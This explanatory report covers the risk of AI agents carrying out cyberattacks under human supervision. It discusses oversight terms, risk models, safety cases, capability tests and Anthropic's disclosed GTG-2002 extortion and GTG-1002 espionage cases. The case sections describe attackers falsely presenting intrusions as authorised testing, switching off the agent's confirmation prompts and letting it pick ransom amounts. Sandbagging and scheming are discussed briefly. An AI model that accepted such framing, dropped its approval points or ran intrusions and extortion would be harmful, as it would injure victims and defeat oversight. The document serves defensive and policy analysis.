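# Managing the risk of cyberattacks carried out by AI systems under human supervision

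## What it means for an AI system to attack under human supervision

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, spy on, alter or disable computer systems without their owner's permission. Attackers have always used software, but until recently a person ran each program, read the output and decided what to try next. AI systems can now do much of that reading and deciding. In an AI attack under human supervision, the AI system does this work while people pick the target, approve certain steps or review the results. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes attackers who supervised an AI system in this way. Whether the supervision makes anyone safer depends on who the supervisor is and what they want to achieve.

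### AI agents and their operators

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. The agent's operator is the person who gives it a target and can approve, redirect or stop its actions.

The model receives the operator's goal as text and writes a command. An ordinary program runs the command and feeds the result back to the model, which writes the next command. The agent repeats this cycle, sometimes thousands of times, until the model produces a final report, a preset limit ends the run, or the operator steps in.

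Engineers call the program around the model its scaffolding. Scaffolding can include approval points, where the agent must wait for a person's decision before it continues. The model itself doesn't require them, so whoever builds the scaffolding decides how many there are and where they go, and an operator who finds them tedious can remove them. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. They expect scaffolding to become the main difference between the most dangerous attackers and the rest, because the individual techniques are spreading to everyone.

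### The stages of an attack

Security teams describe attacks with a shared vocabulary from ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American organisation MITRE maintains. Its top-level categories, called tactics, are the goals an attacker pursues during an attack. Two tactics cover preparation. Reconnaissance is gathering information about the target, and resource development is acquiring the necessary servers, accounts and tools. Initial access is getting into the network, execution is running malicious code there, and persistence is keeping access even if a machine restarts or a password changes.

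Once inside a network, an attacker usually needs more than the first machine offers. Privilege escalation means gaining higher-level permissions, credential access means stealing account names and passwords, discovery means learning how the network is laid out, and lateral movement means going from one system to the next. Stealth means making all this look like normal activity, and defense impairment means breaking the security tools that would reveal it. Command and control means communicating with the compromised machines. The last three tactics serve the attacker's final goal. Collection means gathering the data of interest, exfiltration means moving it out of the network, and impact means manipulating, interrupting or destroying the victim's systems.

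The list above has fifteen tactics. Studies from before the spring of 2026 list fourteen, because MITRE split defense evasion into stealth and defense impairment on April 28 of that year (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). The order above is only for convenience, since MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the tactics as unordered. A single intrusion may not include them all, since a spy who wants to stay unnoticed, for example, has little reason to destroy anything.

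How much a human supervisor's decision matters depends on the stage of the attack. An approval point between reconnaissance and initial access comes before the attacker has entered the victim's network. By the time the attacker needs approval for exfiltration, it is already inside and has stolen passwords.

Attackers do not yet use AI equally at every stage of an attack. Guru and colleagues matched the activity of 832 banned accounts, from March 2025 to March 2026, against the catalogue. They found that 69 percent of the account holders had used AI to prepare attacks by developing tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5 percent had used it for lateral movement, which means moving through a network they had already entered. They chose accounts for which they had enough detail, so the figures do not describe all attackers, or even all the accounts that Anthropic banned.

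### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and military lawyers have long classified automated systems by the role they leave for a person. A person who must approve a system's actions is "in the loop". For example, a banking app that keeps the customer in the loop holds a large payment until they confirm it. *Trusted Autonomy* (2017), an article in an engineering magazine, similarly describes in-the-loop machines as working for a time, then stopping to wait for a human.

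A person who watches and can intervene is on the loop, like a driver using cruise control with a foot near the brake. IEEE's reference page *Human In The Loop* describes this person as intervening only in exceptional cases. A person who neither watches nor intervenes is out of the loop. Most people are out of the loop of their junk mail filter, which deletes messages they never look at.

Whether a human is in the loop depends on which steps one counts as part of the loop. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of an air-to-air missile. The pilot is in the loop when deciding to launch it, but out of the loop once the missile is guiding itself to the target. The same is true of hacking. An operator who approves a break-in and then leaves the agent alone for the afternoon is in the loop for that decision but not for the several hundred that follow.

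Loose use of "in the loop" can hide whether a person approved an AI agent's individual actions. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on cases from the previous months, people "remained in the loop" because they set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, which need not involve approving what the agent does in between. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, an article about the US Department of Defense, argues for dropping the concept because it suited simpler systems and now mostly reassures people that somebody is accountable. That goes too far for cyberattacks, where the labels are still useful if they are attached to a particular action. For example, one can check the claim that a person approved the use of the stolen passwords, but hardly the claim that there was a human in the loop.

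### Three supervisors with different aims

The operator of an attacking agent wants the attack to succeed cheaply and without being noticed. The operator has to judge whether the agent's reports are accurate from the reports themselves and whatever data comes back from the victim. Checking takes time, so an operator who insists on approving each step may slow the attack down, but the operator also fixes the agent's errors. Early in 2026, TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* summarised an international scientific review of AI safety, which described agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost their place in an operation and could not recover from simple errors unless a person helped.

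This kind of supervision does not protect the victim. An operator may call off an attack because the agent's activity is too easy to detect, but this helps the victim only by accident. The overseer is the source of the danger, and better oversight can make the attack more effective, whereas discussions of AI safety usually treat human oversight as protection against what a machine might do.

The person running an authorised test is in a different position, even though the agent may issue the same commands. Organisations hire specialists to attack them and report the weaknesses, a practice called penetration testing. The two sides agree beforehand which systems the tester may touch, by what methods and when. The tester wants to find flaws without causing damage or going beyond the agreed targets. The tester can see the agent's activity, knows the terms of the agreement and can ring the client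 when something looks wrong, but may not notice in time that the agent has reached a system belonging to somebody else.

The provider, the company that supplies the model, wants to stop misuse without locking out paying customers who use the same abilities for defence. Provider monitoring means watching how accounts use the model in order to detect and stop abuse. Its great advantage is that a provider can compare requests from many customers and recognise a pattern that no single victim could. Anthropic used automated safeguards and human investigation to find the 832 accounts. It also sends some requests that could serve either attack or defence through a programme for verified security professionals, because it may not be able to tell from the request alone whether the user has permission.

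A provider normally sees only the activity on its own service, not the victim's network or what an attacker does with another company's model. Account names can also mislead it about who is using the service. In one case from its September report, Anthropic found that attackers had used a stolen access key for about three weeks to target further organisations. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may see none of the activity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes more generally that no single actor can ensure the security of AI agents, because responsibility is spread across developers, the businesses that deploy agents, cloud companies and open-source projects.

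### Risk, baseline and uplift

Risk combines how likely an event is with how much harm it would do. Managing it takes four steps. A hospital, for instance, identifies a threat, such as criminals who lock its files and demand a ransom. It estimates how often that happens to similar hospitals and how much harm a week without patient records would do. It reduces the risk by keeping separate backups and fixing known weaknesses. It then monitors whether these measures work and whether attackers have changed their methods, and repeats the steps based on what it finds.

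To put numbers on the estimate, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the risk of a given type of attack into four factors. Put simply:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year without significant use of AI, that 1 percent of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, which is the baseline. Now suppose AI lets each attacker make 20 attempts a year and raises the success rate to 1.5 percent. With twice as many attempts, each 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the expected harm triples to $1.5 million a year. The extra $1 million is the uplift, the increase over the baseline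 that comes from attackers using AI.

Murray and colleagues distinguish uplift in the chance of success, in the number of attacks and in the ability to reach larger or better-defended targets. Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and looks for the difference in speed, scale and depth. Both uses depend on a comparison that nobody can observe directly, because nobody can rerun a real attack without the AI. Murray and colleagues took most of their baseline statistics from the years before attackers widely adopted AI. Those figures become more dated every year, and newer ones increasingly include attacks that involved AI.

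The traditional risk formula in cybersecurity multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any one of them is zero. Guru and colleagues instead add the components of their score, because they want a high score for someone who has built working malware but has not yet used it on anyone. Their score ranks accounts by how much concern each deserves, and does not measure expected harm or predict whether an attack will succeed.

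Any baseline also depends on who is attacking. A common measure of attackers is the scale of operational capacity, which runs from OC1 to OC5. RAND, an American research organisation, set it out in 2024 to help AI companies judge how well they must guard their models against theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions, which compare each level with a human team.

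| Level | Comparable team | Time and budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; low-priority work by capable groups |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months, up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access |
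| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with state support | A year, up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

The scale rates operations rather than attackers, and a group capable of OC4 work may well put only an OC2 effort into a minor target. AI agents make this distinction more important because an operation comparable to the work of ten professionals no longer implies that ten professionals took part. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that individuals had kept up campaigns against several victims at once, which would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

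Evidence is thinnest for OC4 and OC5 operations, the top of the scale. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most of the groups behind such attacks operate for years before anyone discovers them. A baseline for these operations therefore rests on the small share that someone detected and disclosed.

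## 2024 to early 2025: testing whether a model could help an attacker

In 2024, AI developers had few recorded attacks they could use to judge how much their models helped hackers. But they could test each model before releasing it and decide in advance what to do if it turned out to be dangerous.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment ties a precaution to a test result. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer must hold the model back until they are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published policies of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced they would have one by a 2025 summit in France.

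The "if" half needs a capability threshold, which the primer calls a tripwire. Its worked example, which concerns weapons rather than hacking, is a model that can advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model reached that point would have to make sure that even determined users could not get such advice from it, and that terrorists could not steal the model. The approach also had political appeal, because people who expected dangerous models soon would get safeguards soon, while people who thought such models would never arrive had agreed to little more than some testing.

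The most informative test of whether a model could help an attacker would give novices a model and basic equipment, then count how many of them built a weapon compared with novices who had no model. Nobody will run that experiment because it is too dangerous, so most developers instead set their models much easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails these tasks would presumably fail to help someone build a weapon, but success is much weaker evidence that it could help. The Carnegie Endowment therefore describes a buffer, in which the developer acts once the results suggest that the threshold is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it. Scores can also understate a model's ability, because it might do better with different instructions or more tools, or overstate it, because the model may have memorised similar problems.

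### The argument from inability

A test score alone doesn't show why a release is acceptable. In nuclear power and aviation, developers show this with a safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies do the same. The developer writes the case, somebody independent reviews it, and a board or a regulator uses it to decide. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. An if-then policy covers all of a company's models, whereas a safety case covers one. In the safety case, the developer must also justify the policy's thresholds by explaining why models below them are safe enough.

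In November 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues applied the idea to hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and at the British government's AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. Their template uses an imaginary model to set out what a developer would have to establish, and it contains no test results.

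With the template, a developer argues from inability, meaning that the model could not cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. A developer could also argue from control, meaning that the safeguards would stop the harm, or from trustworthiness, meaning that the model would behave well even though it could cause harm. Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest and best-understood argument, and because developers were already relying on it, sometimes implicitly.

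In their worked example, the claims run from the general to the testable:

1. Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It creates none through familiar kinds of attack.
3. The model cannot raise a technically minded amateur to the level of a junior security professional at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
4. The model scores below a set limit on exercises that stand in for that work.
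5. It scored below the limit in each test setting, and the testers got the best out of it.

To narrow the safety case from cyber risk in general to familiar attacks, the developer has to deal separately with attacks unlike any seen before. Testers cannot design an exercise for a method nobody has imagined, so the developer has to show that it watches for new methods, will revise the safety case if one appears, and can take the model offline in an emergency.

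Each risk model for a familiar attack combines an attacker, a means of harm and a target. The attackers range from a disgruntled worker with no technical skill to a well-resourced state. The means include targeted phishing, writing malware, and finding and exploiting software flaws, and the targets range from poorly protected systems to hardened infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test at least the easiest combinations, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

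The attacker in the example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst or engineer, who knows little or nothing about security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The target is critical national infrastructure, such as energy, water or health services. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the next tier, the "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. Goemans and colleagues call such a rise "uplift", which is narrower than an increase in risk over the baseline. An amateur who uses AI to attack ten times as many organisations, but no more skilfully, gets no uplift under their definition. The researchers acknowledge that the definition leaves out this kind of risk and leave it for later research.

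Testers can't have a model attack a real power station, so the next step uses proxy tasks, which are exercises that stand in for the real work. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the contestant breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string of characters, the flag. One set covers discovering flaws and the other covers exploiting them. A computer can mark the exercises by checking whether the contestant found the flag.

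The developer then has to defend the exercises and the pass mark. The exercises must resemble the real work closely enough, or predict success at it well enough, that failing them is evidence of failure at the real work. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how people at each tier do without AI, ideally by having some of them try the exercises. Suppose, with invented figures, that amateurs with a search engine solve 10 percent of the exercises and apprentices solve 40 percent. A cautious developer might set the pass mark at 30 percent. A score of 15 percent would then support the claim that the model cannot turn an amateur into an apprentice, while a score of 45 percent would mean the developer could not make that claim.

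The last claim in the chain is that the low score reflects the model's ability rather than weak testing. A model that does badly with a plain instruction may do well with better tools or scaffolding, or with extra training on similar tasks. How hard the testers must try depends on the attacker in the risk model, because an amateur will get less out of a model than a state will. For the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the setup until further effort brings little gain. They also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, but judge the models of 2024 very unlikely to be capable of it.

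### How the argument can fail

A defeater is a stated reason why the evidence might not support a claim. Listing defeaters is one of the more useful parts of a safety case because it helps reviewers find weak points in the argument. Several defeaters in the template concern secrecy. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the risk models may omit them. Attackers have no reason to publish their best scaffolding, and a state may have a private collection of software flaws to train a model on. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark low enough to allow for such surprises.

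Other defeaters concern the developer's incentives. A company that wants to release a model may choose exercises at which the model does badly, and it will be reluctant to withdraw a model that people already pay for. Outside review helps with the choice of exercises. The reluctance is harder to fix, and if the company has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw it at all.

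Another defeater is that scores on separate exercises may not show how well a model would do in a whole operation, because real attacks combine skills. This matters particularly when a person supervises the attack. A model might find flaws well but write poor code to exploit them, and its average score would make it look harmless. But an operator who can write that code would find the model very useful.

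### Why the threshold has no number

The template's top claim is that risk is not "unacceptable", a term it does not define numerically. A month earlier, Buhl and colleagues had sketched a numerical definition of unacceptable risk as at least a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Goemans and colleagues, who included two of the same researchers, chose not to set such a threshold for hacking. Nobody could reliably calculate that probability from test scores, so attaching one to capture-the-flag results would have implied false precision. The acceptable level of risk also depends on how much good the model does, which they considered a value judgement for others to make.

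The choice of a qualitative threshold was honest, but a developer under pressure to release can argue about the word "unacceptable" in a way that it could not argue about a number. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that qualitative thresholds leave a lot of room for interpretation. Their template also treats each claim as simply true or false, so it cannot show how doubts about individual claims add up. If ten independent claims are each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent. Goemans and colleagues propose adding probabilities as future work, and Murray and colleagues took up the numerical side of the problem in December 2025.

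### Three ways to run the tests

A developer can run the exercises in three settings, and each leaves out something different about an attack that a person supervises.

In a fully automated test, the model works alone and a program checks whether it has found the flag. Such tests are quick to mark and easy to repeat. But they count a run as a failure even when the agent was one small correction away from success, and making such corrections is much of what an attacker's operator does. A model can therefore score low and still be quite useful to an attacker who supervises it.

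In an automated test with human oversight, a person can give the model further instructions, adjust the scaffolding or offer other guidance. The testers vary the amount of help to find the least the model needs to succeed. This type of test is the closest to a supervised attack, with the tester acting as the attacker's operator, but how well it predicts a real attack depends on the tester. A security expert who knows how the exercise works may steer the agent better than an amateur could in an unfamiliar network. On the other hand, a tester who has only an afternoon may get less out of the agent than a criminal who spends several weeks with it. The test also measures only how much help the agent needs, not how often its reports would mislead a real operator.

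A human uplift study is a randomised trial in which some participants attempt the exercises with AI and others without it. It is the most direct measure of what a person gains from the model, which is what the safety case is about. In the study Goemans and colleagues describe, though, participants use the model through a conversation, so the results don't cover an attacker who builds an agent and lets it run. Such an agent could achieve more than the attacker would by chatting, so Goemans and colleagues also want automated tests. The trials are expensive, and volunteers are a poor substitute for criminals because they may not try as hard and aren't risking arrest.

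None of these settings can show whether a provider would have noticed the attack and closed the account. An argument that a model is unable to help an attacker excludes safeguards by design.

### DeepMind's search for the costly stages

Four months after the template, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, which focused on the resources an attacker needs. They wanted test results to help defenders decide what to protect. A model's high score at taking software apart, for example, doesn't help a hospital decide how to spend its security money. They argued that the main danger of AI was that it could greatly reduce the resources needed for the most demanding stages of an attack. Finding a zero-day, a software flaw that its vendor does not yet know about, can take an expert months, and this has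 kept many attackers from trying. If AI did part of the work, more of them could attempt it.

To find out how attackers were using AI, Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use it in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. The examples they list are mostly requests for help with single steps, such as looking up published flaws, drafting fraudulent business emails or picking out sensitive documents from a large store. Most of the evidence came from known hacking groups from more than 20 countries that had used Google's Gemini models, so it is of little use for understanding attackers who used another company's model or a downloaded one. Rodriguez and colleagues used this and other records of attacks to choose seven types to track, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.

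Rodriguez and colleagues then asked which stages cost attackers the most. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated the days of labour and direct expenses needed to repeat each stage of thirteen well-documented attacks from 2010 onwards, all exceptionally damaging or potentially so. The experts had to assume that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. The researchers converted the labour into money at $500,000 a year. For seven of the attacks, two experts made independent estimates and could revise them after seeing each other's reasoning. For the other six, one expert made the estimates and a second commented.

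Rodriguez and colleagues divided attacks into the seven stages of the Cyberattack Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that is older and less detailed than MITRE's list of tactics. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10 percent of an attack's total cost.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
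|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization: preparing the malicious program | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance: studying the target | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives: theft, spying or destruction | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation: using a flaw to get in | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery: getting the program to the target | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control: directing compromised machines | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
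| Installation: securing lasting access | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The averages can depend heavily on a single attack. Without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500. The ranking of the top two stages is more believable because they were bottlenecks in so many of the attacks. Even so, all the figures come from ten people at one company, who guessed what famous attacks would cost if a well-paid Google employee carried them out. An ordinary ransomware gang pays different wages and attacks easier targets.

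Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag exercises that matched the bottlenecks. The model had no human help and a limit of 30 commands per attempt. It solved 11 exercises: both of the trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 of medium difficulty and one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40 percent of the time at staying hidden and adapting to defences, 30 percent at developing malware, 11 percent at gathering information and 6 percent at exploiting flaws.

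The model often failed because it got the syntax of a command wrong, used options that did not exist, or kept trying small variations on an idea that wasn't working. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that the AI of the time mainly let them work faster and do more. They also noted that most evaluations concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected evasion and persistence, where they thought AI showed significant potential.

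That was a fair reading of a fully automated test in early 2025, but the test probably understated how much the same model could have helped a competent operator. Many people who work with command lines could correct a mistyped option in seconds, and 30 commands is very few for an agent that might otherwise run thousands. Rodriguez and colleagues had originally proposed a score for how far a model cuts an attacker's costs, but they published success rates instead and used them to judge the likely savings at each stage.

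### Do test scores predict harm?

At the start of 2025, two researchers at the technology company Cisco objected to this whole line of work in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025). They pointed out that risk depends on how often attackers use a capability and how much damage they do with it, and that testing a model covers only part of what determines how often it is used. Attackers adopt a tool if it saves money, lets them work at greater scale, needs little skill or helps them avoid detection, so a capability that offers none of these will go unused even if it produces impressive benchmark results.

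Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example was phishing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though language models could write fluent emails and ChatGPT had been released in November 2022. A non-profit group that tracks phishing saw a gradual rise and then a sudden drop in the spring of 2023, and it attributed the drop to the closure of a free service for registering website names. Writing the email may never have been the hard part of phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite an argument that some scammers make their emails obviously suspicious so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, tests of fluency measure the wrong skill.

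The precedent Lukošiūtė and Swanda had in mind was a decade of research on images doctored to fool image-recognition systems. They knew of no documented case of a criminal using the methods in that literature to do harm in practice. They also ran their own, more realistic test with the kind of technical question that an attacker might ask an AI assistant. The models usually complied and were moderately accurate, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk only moderate because the answers gave an attacker limited advantage.

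The objection is right about high scores, since solving many exercises doesn't show how a model will affect crime. But Goemans and colleagues argue from a low score to a low risk. They don't need to forecast how many criminals will adopt the model, because nobody gains from help that the model cannot give. They do need the exercises to reflect the work of a real attack, and they concede that the safety case is less credible without reliable data from experiments on people.

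Rodriguez and colleagues partly answer the objection. They chose their exercises based on real misuse and on cost, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda say is one driver of adoption. But Rodriguez and colleagues did not show that cheaper stages lead to more attacks. Still, the lack of a visible surge in 2023 was a poor guide to the next few years. Before the end of 2025, Anthropic had reported the espionage campaign in which people supervised an AI system that did much of the work.

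### What safety engineers made of it

By 2026, some of the sharpest criticism came from people who knew safety cases from other industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that AI researchers adopted the name but left out most of the method. In established industries, engineers work on a safety case from the start of the design until the system goes out of service. The AI versions mostly begin after training, when a developer has little left to decide except whether to release. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions its makers took throughout its development, and tests without a crash are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where the document serves only to justify a decision somebody has already made.

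An inability case is especially open to this complaint, since it consists almost entirely of the claim that testers looked for a dangerous ability and did not find it. Feakins and colleagues also point out a flaw in the template, which gives no argument connecting the claim about novel attacks to its evidence. The missing argument matters because monitoring and an emergency plan show that a developer would respond to a new kind of attack, not that the model creates no unacceptable risk of one.

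In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed an inability case that Google DeepMind had published. DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised the case as unusually explicit, but found that the test results gave only weak support to the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real use, and moderate support to the narrower claim that it could not reliably do the test tasks. DeepMind also had not defined "severe harm" or made clear whether the system included tools and scaffolding.

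Inability cases for scheming and for hacking rest on the same inference, that a model which fails an exercise lacks the ability. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used its document on scheming to decide on a release or had meant it as research. The reviewers also noticed that the developer was working to give its models many of the abilities that the safety case depended on them not having. The same applies to hacking, because a model that gets better at writing and debugging code for customers also becomes more useful to an attacker. An inability case therefore needs an expiry date, or at least a statement of which results would invalidate it.

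In August, a partly overlapping team raised a further worry in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They observe that under time pressure, and with AI now drafting some of the documents, a company can produce a coherent safety case that the decision-makers do not really understand.

### Whether the argument still works

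A developer cannot use the template's argument from inability for the strongest models of 2026, because they do too well on capture-the-flag exercises. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports results at levels that match the template's tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. No model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time. An amateur with access to such a model without safeguards has help well above the apprentice level that the template treats as the limit.

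Separate exercises don't show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so the AI Security Institute also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to chain many steps together. Mythos Preview completed one of them, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours, in three of ten attempts. It failed on another, called Cooling Tower. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed the corporate network in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A developer who had based a safety case on the earlier failure at Cooling Tower would have had to withdraw it before the next model came out.

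The exercises are also becoming too easy to measure what leading models can do. The institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models then beat that trend, succeeding nearly every time on the institute's longest exercises, which take experts up to 12 hours. The institute had capped how much text a model could process per task, and without the cap the success rates were too high for it to calculate a limit on task length.

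A developer might still claim that its model cannot break into a well-defended network. In April the AI Security Institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could, because the institute's test ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise an agent for setting off alarms. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

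Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) qualifies the result by noting that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons to doubt that the model could break into any company it liked. But they are of little use to a developer who wants to argue that a model is safe because it can't carry out such attacks. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so the developer needs evidence that the model lacks the ability, and doubt about whether it has the ability isn't enough.

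The institute also ran the test with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. This is the correct condition for an inability argument, which claims that the model would be harmless even without safeguards, but it is an important caveat for members of the public who want to know what the released version would do.

Developers can still make the argument for small models that fail beginners' exercises even after testers have tried hard to help them, but failing the hardest test is not enough to support it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did not solve Zero Energy in any attempt, but that doesn't show whether it could help an amateur attack something easier. For the most capable models, developers must use the other arguments that Goemans and colleagues named, and show that their safeguards work or that the model will refuse to do harm. Such a case depends on the restrictions and provider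 monitoring that developers apply in 2026, and capture-the-flag scores don't measure how well those work.

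## August to November 2025: attacks carried out by AI and approved by people

Two attacks that Anthropic disclosed in the second half of 2025 show in unusual detail what people do while an AI agent carries out a real intrusion, and give some idea of how long a provider can take to notice. In both, the attackers used Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets the Claude model write and run programs by itself.

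### One criminal and seventeen organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a case, labelled GTG-2002, in which a criminal stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. Anthropic counted at least 17 organisations "potentially" affected in a single month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies. The Japan Times (2025) reported the figure without the word "potentially". Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and Anthropic did not report how many victims paid.

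The criminal directed the agent throughout the break-ins. They gave it a file of standing instructions that set out their preferred methods and which kinds of victim to prioritise, and falsely described the work as authorised security testing. During live intrusions, the agent scanned networks, identified the important machines and advised on how to get further in. In November, Anthropic described the humans in this case as "very much in the loop".

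Yet the criminal left some of the most important decisions to the AI. According to the August report, the standing instructions were only a guide, and the agent worked out how to get into each network, which data to take and how to word the demands. It read the victims' financial records to decide how much to ask for. It also drew up "profit plans" that compared the options of blackmailing the organisation, selling the data and threatening people named in it. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted by OODA Loop. In a simulated example of the agent's notes that Anthropic published, the criminal had switched off the tool's requests for confirmation.

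These accounts are compatible if "in the loop" means only that a person was there giving orders. The criminal could steer the agent at any moment but, if the simulated notes are accurate, did not have to approve each action, and so was "on the loop" rather than "in the loop" for most individual actions.

Anthropic banned the accounts, began building an automated filter for this kind of activity and gave technical details to its partners. By mid-September it had found another group using the same product against more organisations, with much less human attention.

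### An espionage campaign with approval points

Anthropic labelled the second case GTG-1002 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers sought information from about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In their June 2026 analysis, Guru and colleagues added that the victims included government and critical infrastructure organisations.

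The attackers' scaffolding broke each operation into small jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude and tracked progress. Most of the hacking tools were free ones that security testers also use. Klein said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had to build the scaffolding, which was the hardest part of the system. After that, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

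Anthropic estimated that the AI then did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work of carrying out the attack, and that the operators stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per hacking campaign.

| Stage | What the AI did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Reconnaissance | Studied the systems of several targets at once | Whether the findings justified going further |
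| Breaking in | Found a flaw and prepared a way to use it | Whether to go ahead |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use the stolen passwords, and whether to enter especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched the data and sorted it by its value to a spy | What to take and what to keep |
| Keeping records | Wrote up the whole operation | What to do next |

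Each approval covered many actions. Once the operators had authorised the use of stolen passwords, the agent tried them on one system after another and chose its next target. It requested further approval only before entering the most sensitive systems.

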